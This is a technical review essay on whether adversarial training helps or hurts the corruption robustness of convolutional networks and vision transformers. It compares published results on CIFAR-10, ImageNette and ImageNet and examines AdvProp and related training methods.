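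Liu and colleagues conclude that self-attention is not essential for this kind of robustness. They credit three features of modern designs: cutting the input into patches, larger filters, and fewer activation and normalisation layers. They did not test these features separately, but cite *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), which did. That paper describes convolutional networks without attention that borrow all three features from transformers. To imitate patches, the first layer applies a filter 4 to 16 pixels wide and moves it by its full width, so neighbouring positions don't overlap. The paper concludes that this patch step explains much of the robustness that Bai and colleagues had found in transformers.

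The benchmark can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training, because Liu and colleagues collected most of the ordinarily trained networks already trained. ViT's poor scores are probably due in large part to its training. Herrmann and colleagues' best recipe gave ViT-B/16 an mCE of 52.5%, which would put it ahead of Swin in the middle row. ResNets also improve greatly with modern training. The ResNet-200 that Bai and colleagues trained for 300 epochs reached 59.2% accuracy on corrupted images, while the smallest ConvNeXt's mCE corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 61%. Much of ConvNeXt's lead over older ResNets may therefore come from better training.

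The evidence suggests that transformers are a few points more robust to corruptions than ResNets at equal clean accuracy, but not that they are more robust than convolutional networks in general. A fair test of adversarial training should therefore compare each adversarially trained network with a normally trained one that has the same architecture, data, augmentation and regularisation, and should include ConvNeXt as well as ResNet.

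## Does the same adversarial training affect convolutional networks and transformers differently?

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduces accuracy on corrupted images more for transformers than for convolutional networks, mainly because transformers lose more accuracy on clean images. The difference nearly disappears on larger images. On full ImageNet, most networks of both kinds get worse at classifying corrupted images, and networks of the same kind differ from each other far more than the two kinds differ on average. One transformer, ViT-B, improves there, but probably because the normally trained ViT-B it was compared with had a weak training recipe.

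The evidence comes mainly from two studies. Liu, Tang and colleagues compared 20 architectures on small datasets, and Liu, Dong and colleagues compared convolutional networks and transformers on ImageNet.

### Twenty architectures on small datasets

Liu, Tang and colleagues trained each of 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 twice, once normally and once against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary of radius 8/255. All 20 had the same augmentation, optimiser (AdamW), batch size and number of epochs (100), though some transformers had a lower learning rate. The augmentation was AutoAugment, a strong method that includes contrast and brightness changes. The setup meets most of the conditions for a fair test, although ConvNeXt is not among the 20.

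In the appendix to their paper, Liu, Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet categories with pictures 224 pixels wide. They augmented the pictures only by cropping, mirroring and changing colours, because adversarial training on ImageNet pictures often fails to converge with strong augmentation.

Each cell in the table gives accuracy after ordinary training, then after adversarial training. The brackets show the change in percentage points.

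| Network | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Corrupted, CIFAR-10-C | Corrupted, ImageNette-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Convolutional** | | | |
| ResNet | 95.6 → 87.9 | 81.2 → 79.2 (−2.0) | 63.1 → 57.8 (−5.3) |
| Wide ResNet | 96.5 → 89.5 | 83.9 → 81.5 (−2.4) | 60.8 → 61.2 (+0.4) |
| ResNeXt | 95.6 → 87.1 | 80.4 → 77.8 (−2.7) | 58.7 → 59.4 (+0.8) |
| PreAct ResNet | 95.9 → 88.0 | 82.2 → 79.0 (−3.2) | 63.6 → 62.2 (−1.4) |
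| DenseNet | 94.4 → 83.2 | 79.7 → 74.6 (−5.1) | 67.3 → 66.5 (−0.8) |
| VGG | 94.0 → 84.3 | 81.2 → 75.9 (−5.4) | 63.3 → 61.8 (−1.6) |
| **With attention** | | | |
| ViT | 86.7 → 78.8 | 77.1 → 71.9 (−5.2) | 61.2 → 56.2 (−5.0) |
| Swin | 91.6 → 80.4 | 77.6 → 71.4 (−6.3) | 53.6 → 52.9 (−0.7) |
| CCT | 92.3 → 81.2 | 79.0 → 72.6 (−6.4) | 60.2 → 60.7 (+0.5) |
| LeViT | 89.0 → 77.1 | 78.3 → 70.5 (−7.8) | 53.2 → 49.1 (−4.1) |
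| ViTAE | 88.2 → 75.4 | 75.9 → 67.6 (−8.3) | 67.8 → 64.4 (−3.4) |
| BoTNet | 94.2 → 80.8 | 81.0 → 72.7 (−8.3) | 62.4 → 65.6 (+3.2) |
| CvT | 87.8 → 73.8 | 75.1 → 66.3 (−8.8) | 61.7 → 61.9 (+0.2) |
| CPVT | 90.3 → 78.6 | 79.7 → 70.7 (−8.9) | 66.0 → 60.7 (−5.3) |
| CeiT | 85.2 → 71.6 | 74.0 → 65.1 (−8.9) | 66.1 → 63.7 (−2.5) |
| CoAtNet | 90.7 → 77.7 | 79.9 → 70.3 (−9.6) | 65.2 → 64.8 (−0.4) |
| MobileViT | 91.5 → 77.5 | 80.5 → 70.2 (−10.3) | 63.7 → 62.3 (−1.4) |
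| PVTv2 | 88.3 → 76.0 | 79.8 → 69.1 (−10.7) | 67.5 → 64.7 (−2.8) |
| **Neither** | | | |
| PoolFormer | 89.3 → 73.7 | 77.6 → 66.5 (−11.1) | 56.1 → 43.3 (−12.8) |
| MLP-Mixer | 83.4 → 62.9 | 70.7 → 57.1 (−13.6) | 64.2 → 61.3 (−3.0) |

Adversarial training lowers the corruption accuracy of all 20 networks on CIFAR-10. The six convolutional networks lose 2.0 to 5.4 points and the twelve with attention lose 5.2 to 10.7, so the two ranges barely overlap. However, large losses don't require attention, since the two networks that lose the most are PoolFormer, which mixes patches by simple averaging, and MLP-Mixer, and neither uses it.

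On ImageNette the pattern is much weaker. Adversarial training raises corruption accuracy for five networks, two convolutional and three with attention, and BoTNet gains the most. After adversarial training, DenseNet has the highest corruption accuracy, and the next five networks all use attention. Of those attention networks, all but BoTNet were already ahead of every convolutional network except DenseNet after ordinary training, so their lead didn't come from adversarial training.

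A network's loss on corrupted images is the clean accuracy it loses minus any narrowing of the gap. Averaging the published figures by family gives the following, in percentage points:

| | Clean accuracy lost | Gap narrowed by | Corruption accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 8.7 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, with attention | 12.3 | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| ImageNette, convolutional | 5.8 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
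| ImageNette, with attention | 5.9 | 4.1 | 1.8 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers corruption accuracy by 4.8 points more in networks with attention than in convolutional ones. About three quarters of that difference comes from a larger loss of clean accuracy. The rest arises because the gap between clean and corruption accuracy narrows less in networks with attention, where it was smaller to begin with (11.5 points against 13.9) and so had less room to narrow. On ImageNette, the two families lose the same amount of clean accuracy, and their losses on corrupted images differ by half a point. That difference is far smaller than the spread within each family, which is six points for the convolutional networks and more than eight for those with attention.

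### Why transformers lose more clean accuracy on CIFAR-10

Patch size is one likely reason. A four-pixel-wide patch spans an eighth of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, the same fraction as a 28-pixel-wide patch on ImageNet. Liu, Tang and colleagues varied the patch size of PVTv2 and, in a separate experiment, replaced the attention stages of CoAtNet with convolutional ones. In the last column below, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack in a set of $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks.

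| Network on CIFAR-10 | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial | Loss | Under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2, 4-pixel patches | 88.3% | 76.0% | 12.4 | 33.5% |
| PVTv2, 2-pixel patches | 93.0% | 83.8% | 9.2 | 31.2% |
| PVTv2, 1-pixel patches | 94.6% | 87.5% | 7.1 | 21.1% |
| CoAtNet, three attention stages | 90.8% | 74.3% | 16.6 | 30.3% |
| CoAtNet, no attention | 91.4% | 79.1% | 12.3 | 27.6% |
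| ResNet | 95.6% | 87.9% | 7.7 | 14.3% |

With 1-pixel patches, the transformer PVTv2 loses slightly less clean accuracy than ResNet. But smaller patches don't always reduce the loss, since ViT loses slightly more with 2-pixel patches than with 4-pixel ones.

The CoAtNet experiment isolates the effect of attention better because its two versions, with and without attention, are almost equally accurate after ordinary training. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about four points more in the version with attention. But the version without it loses 12.3 points, far more than ResNet, so other parts of the design matter too. Liu, Tang and colleagues tested these variants only on clean and attacked images, so their accuracy on corrupted images has to be inferred. It would probably follow clean accuracy, as it does in the main comparison.

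A shortage of training data may matter as much as architecture. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ViT on CIFAR-10 with a variant of adversarial training at radius 8/255. They added images from a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic images. Without generated images, the ViT classified 77.2% of clean images correctly, close to the 78.8% in the table of 20 networks. With a mix of 90% generated and 10% real images, it reached 94.4%.

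With enough data, the transformer also overtakes the convolutional network in clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained both types on 50 million generated images for the same number of epochs. A ViT with 85 million parameters reached 94.4% clean accuracy, compared with 93.3% for a wide ResNet three times as large. The ViT's result depended heavily on the optimiser. It reached only 75.1% with plain stochastic gradient descent, which is common for wide ResNets, while changing the optimiser had almost no effect on a smaller wide ResNet.

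Wu and colleagues measured resistance to attacks, not corruptions. If their ViT had the same 6.9-point gap that Liu, Tang and colleagues found for their adversarially trained ViT, it would classify about 87% of CIFAR-10-C correctly, more than any network in the table. That estimate may be too optimistic, but it suggests that much of the transformers' larger losses on CIFAR-10 could come from having only 50,000 training images.

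### Resistance to unfamiliar attacks and weight sparsity

Liu, Tang and colleagues trained every network against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, then tested them against $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks as well. PVTv2 and CoAtNet were the most accurate when networks had to withstand all three types of attack, at 33.5% and 32.2%, compared with 14.3% for ResNet. The researchers propose that weight sparsity, meaning that most of a network's weights are close to zero, explains the difference.

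A linear classifier shows why sparse weights could help. It computes a score $w \cdot x$ from an image $x$. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary of radius $\varepsilon$ can shift every input value by up to $\varepsilon$, which changes the score by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose two CIFAR-10 classifiers each have weights with $\ell_2$ norm 1. If one spreads its weight evenly over all 3,072 inputs, its absolute weights add up to about 55. If the other spreads its weight evenly over only 30 inputs, they add up to about 5.5, so the same adversary can change its score only a tenth as much.

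The formal argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. A lower value guarantees a smaller difference between training and test performance. For linear classifiers whose weights have an $\ell_p$ norm of at most $\Theta$, trained on $n$ images with $d$ input values each, adversarial training raises the complexity by at most

$$\varepsilon\,\Theta\,\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

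With a limit on the $\ell_2$ norm ($p=2$), this term grows with the square root of $d$. With a limit on the $\ell_1$ norm ($p=1$), which encourages sparse weights, the term does not depend on $d$. Liu, Tang and colleagues extend the argument to a simplified transformer block and find that the attention weights in CoAtNet are sparser than its convolutional weights.

This mathematics limits how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images when both come from the same source and face the same kind of adversary. It doesn't cover corruptions such as fog or blur, because corrupted images come from a different distribution. The measured losses also don't follow sparsity. The table shows ten of the networks with a reported sparsity ratio, which is the share of weights smaller than 1% of the largest one.

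| Network, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 | Share of weights near zero | Under the worst attack | Change on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoTNet | 0.77 | 23.2% | −8.3 |
| ViTAE | 0.74 | 28.1% | −8.3 |
| CPVT | 0.67 | 28.5% | −8.9 |
| ViT | 0.65 | 29.2% | −5.2 |
| MobileViT | 0.40 | 24.4% | −10.3 |
| CCT | 0.32 | 26.8% | −6.4 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.22 | 27.4% | −13.6 |
| ResNet | 0.15 | 14.3% | −2.0 |
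| PreAct ResNet | 0.14 | 15.1% | −3.2 |
| ResNeXt | 0.12 | 12.2% | −2.7 |

The three networks with the fewest near-zero weights lose the least on corrupted images. PVTv2 and CoAtNet, which Liu, Tang and colleagues describe as the sparsest, lose about ten points each.

Sparsity only partly explains robustness, even to attacks. BoTNet has a much higher sparsity ratio than MLP-Mixer but withstands fewer attacks. When Liu, Tang and colleagues penalised large weights in ResNet to make it sparser, its accuracy under the worst attack rose by only about two points, a small part of its deficit. The ratio is also easily distorted, because a single unusually large weight raises the threshold for every other weight.

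Resistance to unfamiliar attacks generally predicts corruption accuracy poorly. On ImageNette, the adversarially trained PreAct ResNet withstands the full set of attacks on only 2.5% of images, compared with 48.6% for CvT. Yet the two correctly classify almost the same share of corrupted images, 62.2% and 61.9%.

### Patches and convolutional stems

Research on the first layers of a network, called the stem, has a similar limitation. ResNet's stem slides a fairly large filter over overlapping regions of the image. ViT and ConvNeXt use a patch stem, which cuts the image into separate squares. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) turned a ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt step by step and retrained it at each stage on ImageNet against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary of radius 4/255.

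| Network | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ attack, 4/255 | $\ell_2$ attack, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| With a patch stem | 61.4% | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| With a patch stem and GELU | 64.4% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| The same, with depth-wise convolutions | 64.6% | 35.0% | 38.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 65.2% | 37.9% | 29.5% |

GELU is a smoother version of the function that determines each unit's output, and depth-wise convolutions filter each channel separately. The patch stem alone more than doubles accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack, which was not used in training, even though the network has no attention. Much of the transformers' apparent advantage against such unseen attacks may therefore come from patches.

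Clean accuracy is the more relevant column for corruptions, because a network that loses less clean accuracy in adversarial training should usually do better on corrupted images. Combining all three changes raises clean accuracy by 3.9 points. Croce and Hein trained for only 16 epochs and tested on 1,000 images, so differences of a point or two between the rows are uncertain.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) replaced the patch stems of ViTs and ConvNeXts with convolutional ones. This made both kinds of network more resistant to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and improved resistance to $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, which weren't used in training, even more. With convolutional stems, ConvNeXt did best against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and ViT did best against the unfamiliar ones. Resistance to such attacks only weakly predicts corruption accuracy on ImageNette,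 so neither ranking necessarily holds for noise or fog.

### Both families on full ImageNet

Liu, Dong and colleagues trained ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin on ImageNet against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary of radius 4/255, using three search steps for each update. They used existing pretrained models for most of the ordinary networks and took the adversarially trained XCiTs from another group, so those rows also differ in training recipe. The scores are 1 minus mCE, in percent, where mCE measures error relative to AlexNet's. AlexNet misclassifies about 79% of ImageNet-C, so a ten-point change in this score corresponds to roughly eight points of corruption accuracy.

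| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 1 minus mCE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24 million | 75.9 → 66.1 | 23.3 → 15.3 | −8.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 42 million | 77.3 → 70.4 | 29.6 → 20.6 | −9.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 57 million | 78.2 → 72.4 | 30.7 → 24.4 | −6.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 66 million | 81.5 → 70.1 | 40.4 → 18.5 | −21.9 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 48 million | 83.2 → 76.1 | 50.5 → 36.5 | −14.0 |
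| ConvNeXt-B | 84 million | 83.8 → 77.1 | 53.2 → 38.8 | −14.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 189 million | 84.3 → 78.1 | 55.4 → 40.7 | −14.7 |
| ViT-S | 21 million | 74.4 → 70.2 | 32.0 → 27.8 | −4.2 |
| ViT-B | 83 million | 75.8 → 73.4 | 34.3 → 36.6 | +2.3 |
| Swin-S | 47 million | 83.2 → 75.8 | 45.1 → 37.1 | −8.0 |
| Swin-B | 84 million | 83.4 → 76.8 | 45.6 → 39.3 | −6.3 |
| XCiT-S | 45 million | 82.4 → 73.3 | 50.1 → 28.5 | −21.6 |
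| XCiT-M | 80 million | 82.6 → 74.1 | 50.5 → 30.2 | −20.3 |
| XCiT-L | 180 million | 83.0 → 75.1 | 50.2 → 32.0 | −18.2 |

The average change is −12.6 points for the seven convolutional networks and −10.9 for the seven transformers. The changes vary much more within each family, spanning nearly 16 points among the convolutional networks and 24 among the transformers. Without the XCiTs, the transformers lose an average of four points, so the apparent difference between the families depends largely on which transformers a study includes.

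Part of this spread comes from differences between the ordinary networks. The wide ResNet-50 loses far more than ResNet-101, but after adversarial training the two are within about two points of each other. The ordinary wide ResNet-50 is unusually accurate, even compared with the deeper ResNet-152, which suggests that its developers used a more modern recipe. The ordinary ResNet-50 has the same mCE (76.7%) that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured for the standard ResNet-50. Its adversarially trained counterpart had stronger augmentation and still lost eight points, so the adversarial examples themselves probably do more harm than the table shows.

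Swin and ConvNeXt offer the fairest comparison between families. At each of two sizes, they have almost the same number of parameters, similar clean accuracy after ordinary training and the same adversarial training recipe. Their ordinary training recipes also share most of their augmentation and regularisation. Adversarial training lowers ConvNeXt's corruption accuracy by 14 points at both sizes, and Swin's by eight and six. The two still finish almost level, at 36.5% and 37.1% for the small versions and 38.8% and 39.3% for the larger ones, so ConvNeXt's greater loss removes the lead it had over Swin after ordinary training. For someone who needs an adversarially trained network anyway, the choice between them hardly affects corruption accuracy.

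Older convolutional networks do much worse on corrupted images. The adversarially trained ResNet-152 has nearly the same clean accuracy as ViT-B (72.4% and 73.4%), but its corruption score is 12 points lower. This gap reflects training as well as architecture, because the ResNets were trained for 95 epochs and the other networks for 300, as the newer training recipe did not suit ResNet. ConvNeXt's results make it unlikely that convolution itself is the cause.

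The shift towards low frequencies doesn't distinguish convolutional networks from transformers either. Liu, Dong and colleagues measured how much high-frequency detail they could remove from each correctly classified image before the network's prediction changed. A lower score means that the network needs less fine detail. Adversarial training lowered the score from 32.1 to 22.8 for ResNet-50, from 28.1 to 21.6 for Swin-B and from 28.5 to 21.3 for ViT-B. Swin-B and ViT-B ended up with almost equal scores, although adversarial training reduced corruption accuracy for one and increased it for the other.

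As corruptions become more severe, adversarially trained convolutional networks and transformers both lose accuracy more slowly than normally trained ones. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to a greater reliance on shape, since severe corruption destroys texture first. Kireev and colleagues earlier found a similar dependence on severity with a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. Averaging over all five severity levels therefore understates how well adversarially trained networks compare with normally trained ones on the most severely corrupted images.

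### Larger transformers

Larger adversarially trained networks score higher in both families. Swin improves from 37.1% to 39.3% to 43.4% between its small and large versions, and ConvNeXt improves from 36.5% to 40.7%. Swin-L has the highest score of any adversarially trained network in the benchmark, but it is still well below the ordinary ConvNeXt-S, which scores 50.5% with a quarter of the parameters. There is no ordinary Swin-L trained on ImageNet alone for comparison, but a version pre-trained on ImageNet-21K without adversarial training scores 61.3%.

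Starting from a pre-trained network doesn't necessarily help. Liu, Dong and colleagues began adversarial training of ViT-B from the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The resulting model had 69.0% clean accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a ViT-B trained from random weights, and was less resistant to attacks. They suggest that adversarial training largely rebuilt the encoder instead of using what it had learned. For Swin-B, pre-training on ImageNet-21K raised clean accuracy after adversarial training by less than a percentage point. They tested on 1,000 clean and attacked images, not corrupted ones, so the effect on corruption accuracy could differ.

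### Does adversarial training really help ViT-B?

ViT-B is the only network in the ImageNet table that does better on corruptions after adversarial training. Liu, Dong and colleagues suggest that adversarial images act as extra augmentation, which makes up for ViT's weak built-in assumptions about images. ViT has to learn from data that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, so more varied training images could help it more than they help convolutional networks.

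The result for ViT-S weakens this explanation, because ViT-S has the same built-in assumptions as ViT-B, yet its corruption score falls by 4.2 points. Liu, Dong and colleagues describe ViT as an exception partly because both sizes improve on average over ten test sets, which also include sketches, artworks and pictures with altered styles. Their argument could still hold if the larger ViT overfits more and so needs augmentation more, but they don't test this.

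A difference in training recipes is a simpler explanation. The adversarially trained ViTs were trained with RandAugment, Mixup, random erasing (which blanks out part of a picture), label smoothing (which makes the target answers less certain) and weight averaging. Liu, Dong and colleagues don't give the recipe for the ordinary ViT-B, but its scores (75.8% clean accuracy and an mCE of 65.7%) are close to those of a ViT-B that Herrmann and colleagues trained with CutMix as its main augmentation (75.5% and 64.1%). The ordinary ViT-B was therefore probably trained with much less augmentation than the adversarial version.

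The adversarially trained ViT-B does worse than a stronger baseline. Herrmann and colleagues' ViT-B with RandAugment, dropout and stochastic depth had an mCE of 52.5% without adversarial training, almost 11 points better than the adversarially trained ViT-B's 63.4%. Their network with Mixup alone also did slightly better, at 61.8%.

| Network | Ordinary version used for comparison | Clean accuracy | Change in 1 minus mCE |
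|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | From the benchmark | −2.4 | +2.3 |
| ViT-B | Herrmann and colleagues' best 224-pixel recipe | −6.5 | −10.9 |
| Swin-B | From the benchmark | −6.6 | −6.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B | From the benchmark | −6.7 | −14.4 |

With the better baseline, ViT-B loses almost exactly as much clean accuracy as Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, and its loss of accuracy on corrupted images falls between theirs. This comparison is across studies, and Herrmann and colleagues' recipe isn't identical to the one used for adversarial training. Still, the effect of the missing augmentation is more than large enough to explain a 2.3-point gain.

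The ordinary ViT-S also seems to have had a weak training recipe. Its score corresponds to about 46% accuracy on corrupted images, whereas Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S, which has nearly the same architecture, reached 57.2% after 300 epochs of ordinary training. Adversarial training therefore probably hurts ViT-S by more than the measured 4.2 points.

Strong augmentation also matters within adversarial training. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested a Swin-S on 1,000 images while adding one part of the recipe at a time. RandAugment, Mixup, label smoothing and weight averaging together raised clean accuracy from 73.9% to 76.6%, and accuracy under attack from 48.7% to 55.6%. The adversarially trained Swin-S and ConvNeXt-S differ by only 1.3 points under the same attack. The recipe could affect corruption accuracy by a similarly large amount, which may be why another group's XCiTs do so much worse than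 Swin after adversarial training.

A proper test of the augmentation hypothesis would train ViT-B with the full recipe and remove only the adversary. Adversarial images could still help ViT when they supplement clean images instead of replacing them.

### Perturbation radius and attention

The main comparisons of the two families use one large radius per dataset, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette and 4/255 on ImageNet. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the best radius for corruptions was only 1/255 or 2/255, and 8/255 removed most or all of the benefit. Adversarial training therefore tends to do harm at the radii these studies use, and the family that it harms less may not be the one that would gain more at a small radius.

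Theory gives some reason to expect transformers to respond to the radius in their own way. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analyse a simplified ViT with one attention layer. In their model, each image consists of several patches. One patch contains a signal $\mu$ that reveals the category, and the others contain random noise. Attention is useful because it can learn to give the signal patch more weight. The adversary may change every patch by an $\ell_2$ length of up to $\tau$, and the outcome depends on how $\tau$ compares with the strength of the signal, $\|\mu\|$:

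1. If $\tau$ is small, training proceeds much as it would without an adversary, and attention learns to find the signal patch.
2. If $\tau$ is moderate, the perturbations cancel the difference between signal and noise in the updates to the attention weights. Attention stays nearly uniform, and the network behaves like a linear classifier that averages all the patches.
3. If $\tau$ is large, the network no longer generalises well.

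In the first two cases, Zhang and colleagues bound the share of errors on attacked images by

$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\big(1-\tau/\|\mu\|\big)^2\Big),$$

where $C$ is a constant, $d$ is the number of values per patch, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose the exponent is −8 without an adversary, which limits errors to 0.03%. If $\tau$ is half the signal strength, the exponent shrinks to −2, and the limit rises to 13.5%. The corresponding bound for clean images doesn't contain $\tau$ at all, so this theory doesn't explain the steady fall in clean accuracy that real networks show as the radius grows.

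Real transformers also probably do not reach the second case, in which attention is nearly uniform, at the radii in use. Croce and Hein examined a DeiT-S adversarially trained on ImageNet at a radius of 4/255. Its attention was concentrated on the object, with different parts of the attention layer focused on different features, and was easier to interpret than that of the ordinary DeiT-S. The simplified model assumes a single informative patch, whereas an object in a photograph usually covers many, which may make attention harder to disrupt.

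Adversarially training ViT, Swin, ResNet and ConvNeXt at perturbation radii from 0.5/255 to 8/255, and comparing each with a matched model trained normally, would separate the effect of architecture from the effect of a radius that is too large. Results on ImageNet-C would be the most useful. Convolutional networks have gained very little there even at their best radius, so a clear gain for a transformer would show a difference between the families.

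## Can adversarial images be used so that convolutional networks gain corruption accuracy?

Adversarial images can raise the corruption accuracy of convolutional networks, even on full ImageNet, where ordinary adversarial training has mostly lowered it. AdvProp, which trains on clean and adversarial images together but normalises them separately, raised a ResNet-50's corruption accuracy by about 6.5 points. Adversarial Noise Training, in which the adversary picks a type of random noise, raised it by 11 points, but by less than half as much on corruptions other than noise. Relaxed perceptual adversarial training (RLAT) alters the network's internal signals as well as the image's pixels. It works well on CIFAR-10 but adds only about one point on ImageNet-100.

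### AdvProp

Xie and colleagues set out to address the problem that clean and adversarial images have different statistics inside the network. In a hypothetical example, a unit's input averages 2 on clean images and 4 on adversarial ones. A batch-norm layer given equal numbers of both subtracts their combined mean of 3, which leaves the clean images centred at −1 and the adversarial ones at +1. Using a separate layer for each type would centre both at zero.

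The researchers first tried keeping adversarial and clean images separate, training on adversarial images for 175 epochs and then fine-tuning on clean ones. EfficientNet-B7, the largest of eight convolutional networks numbered B0 to B7, gained 0.3 points of clean accuracy over ordinary training, but B3 lost 0.2. Fine-tuning may overwrite part of what a network has learned from adversarial images, so the researchers designed AdvProp to train on both kinds of image at once. It adds an auxiliary copy of every batch-norm layer.

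1. Take a batch of clean images and search for an adversarial version of each with PGD, running the network with its auxiliary batch-norm layers.
2. Pass the clean images through the network with the main batch-norm layers and compute their loss.
3. Pass the adversarial images through with the auxiliary layers and compute their loss.
4. Add the two losses and update the weights. Both sets of images train the same filters.

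If $b$ stands for the main batch-norm layers and $b'$ for the auxiliary ones, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\,b,\,b'}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, b, x, y) + \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, b', x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Only the main layers remain at test time, so the network is no larger or slower than an ordinary one. The $\ell_\infty$ radius was between 1/255 and 4/255. Earlier studies that mixed clean and adversarial images on ImageNet used 16/255 and lost clean accuracy.

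The table gives results after ordinary training, then after AdvProp. Both versions of each network used AutoAugment, so augmentation doesn't explain the difference.

| Network | Clean accuracy on ImageNet | mCE on ImageNet-C | Change in mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% → 77.6% | 70.7% → 66.2% | −4.5 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 79.2% → 79.6% | 65.1% → 60.2% | −4.9 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 80.3% → 80.5% | 64.1% → 61.4% | −2.7 |
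| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7% → 81.9% | 62.9% → 57.8% | −5.1 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.0% → 83.3% | 60.7% → 58.6% | −2.1 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.7% → 84.3% | 62.3% → 56.2% | −6.1 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 84.2% → 84.8% | 60.6% → 53.6% | −7.0 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% → 85.2% | 59.4% → 52.9% | −6.5 |

Every network improves with AdvProp on both clean and corrupted images, and the three largest improve most. B7's reduction in mCE corresponds to a gain of roughly five points in corruption accuracy. Larger EfficientNets are designed for larger pictures, but Xie and colleagues tested all of them on ImageNet-C at 224 pixels. Without AdvProp, networks larger than B4 do little better than B4 at this size, so some of the larger networks' extra gain may come from AdvProp making them more tolerant of small pictures.

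The gains in clean accuracy are less certain for small networks. The table shows each network's best result from four radii, and Xie and colleagues compared the radii on the same validation images they used to report accuracy. At a fixed radius of 4/255, B0 scores 77.1%, slightly lower than with ordinary training. B7 scores higher than with ordinary training at all four radii.

### A repeat on ResNet and the cost of AdvProp

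Xie and colleagues also found that AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of four ResNets by 0.4 to 0.8 points, but they did not report ImageNet-C results for these networks. *Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports ImageNet-C results for a ResNet-50. Cihang Xie, who led the original study, also worked on this one, so it is not a fully independent check.

Like Bai and colleagues, they report an "mCE" that is very probably a plain error rate. Their figure for an ordinary ResNet-50 is 58.5%, which gives a corruption accuracy of 41.5%. The table converts all their scores this way.

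| Training of ResNet-50 | Computation | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 105 epochs | 1× | 76.2% | 41.5% |
| AdvProp, five search steps | 7× | 77.0% | 48.0% |
| AdvProp, one search step | 3× | 77.5% | 45.7% |
| AdvProp, five search steps, 15 epochs | 1× | 66.8% | 33.8% |
| AdvProp, one search step, 35 epochs | 1× | 73.9% | 40.4% |
| Fast AdvProp | 1× | 76.5% | 43.6% |

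AdvProp with five search steps needs seven times the computation of ordinary training, because it makes five passes over each image to find the perturbation, one to train on the adversarial image and one to train on the clean one. If AdvProp stops when it has used as much computation as ordinary training, it does worse on both measures.

Fast AdvProp saves computation by turning only a fifth of the images into adversarial ones, searching for a single step, and reusing the gradients from that search to update the weights. It keeps about a third of the gain in corruption accuracy. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 gain slightly more from it, at 3.0 and 2.5 points. Longer training might account for part of the full 6.5-point gain, because Mei and colleagues did not give an ordinary ResNet-50 seven times the computation.

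### Are the separate batch-norm layers necessary?

Kireev and colleagues question whether AdvProp's main idea is needed. On CIFAR-10-C, their ResNet-18 reached 82.9% accuracy with AdvProp and 82.7% with ordinary batch normalisation and fully adversarial training at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 1/255. The difference could be chance, since the standard deviation was 0.2 points when they trained the same network three times with RLAT. They argue for the simpler method because AdvProp takes up to 50% more training time for the same number of adversarial images.

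However, the comparison changes two things, because fully adversarial training drops both the clean images and the separate layers. When Kireev and colleagues kept half the images clean and used a single set of layers, accuracy was lower than with adversarial images alone. The separate layers therefore seem to help when half the images are clean, but on CIFAR-10 a network trained only on adversarial images does about as well.

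Equal averages also hide different strengths. AdvProp keeps more clean accuracy than fully adversarial training (94.7% against 93.3%) and does better at low severities, but worse at the highest. The results for individual corruptions compare it with $\ell_2$ adversarial training:

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C | Ordinary | AdvProp | $\ell_2$ adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
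| Impulse noise | 51.4% | 71.8% | 75.1% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 88.2% | 77.5% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 68.6% | 63.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 92.8% | 92.0% |

AdvProp has a smaller gain on noise but avoids almost all of the loss on fog. It is clearly the better of the two for a camera that works in fog, although their averages differ by only half a point.

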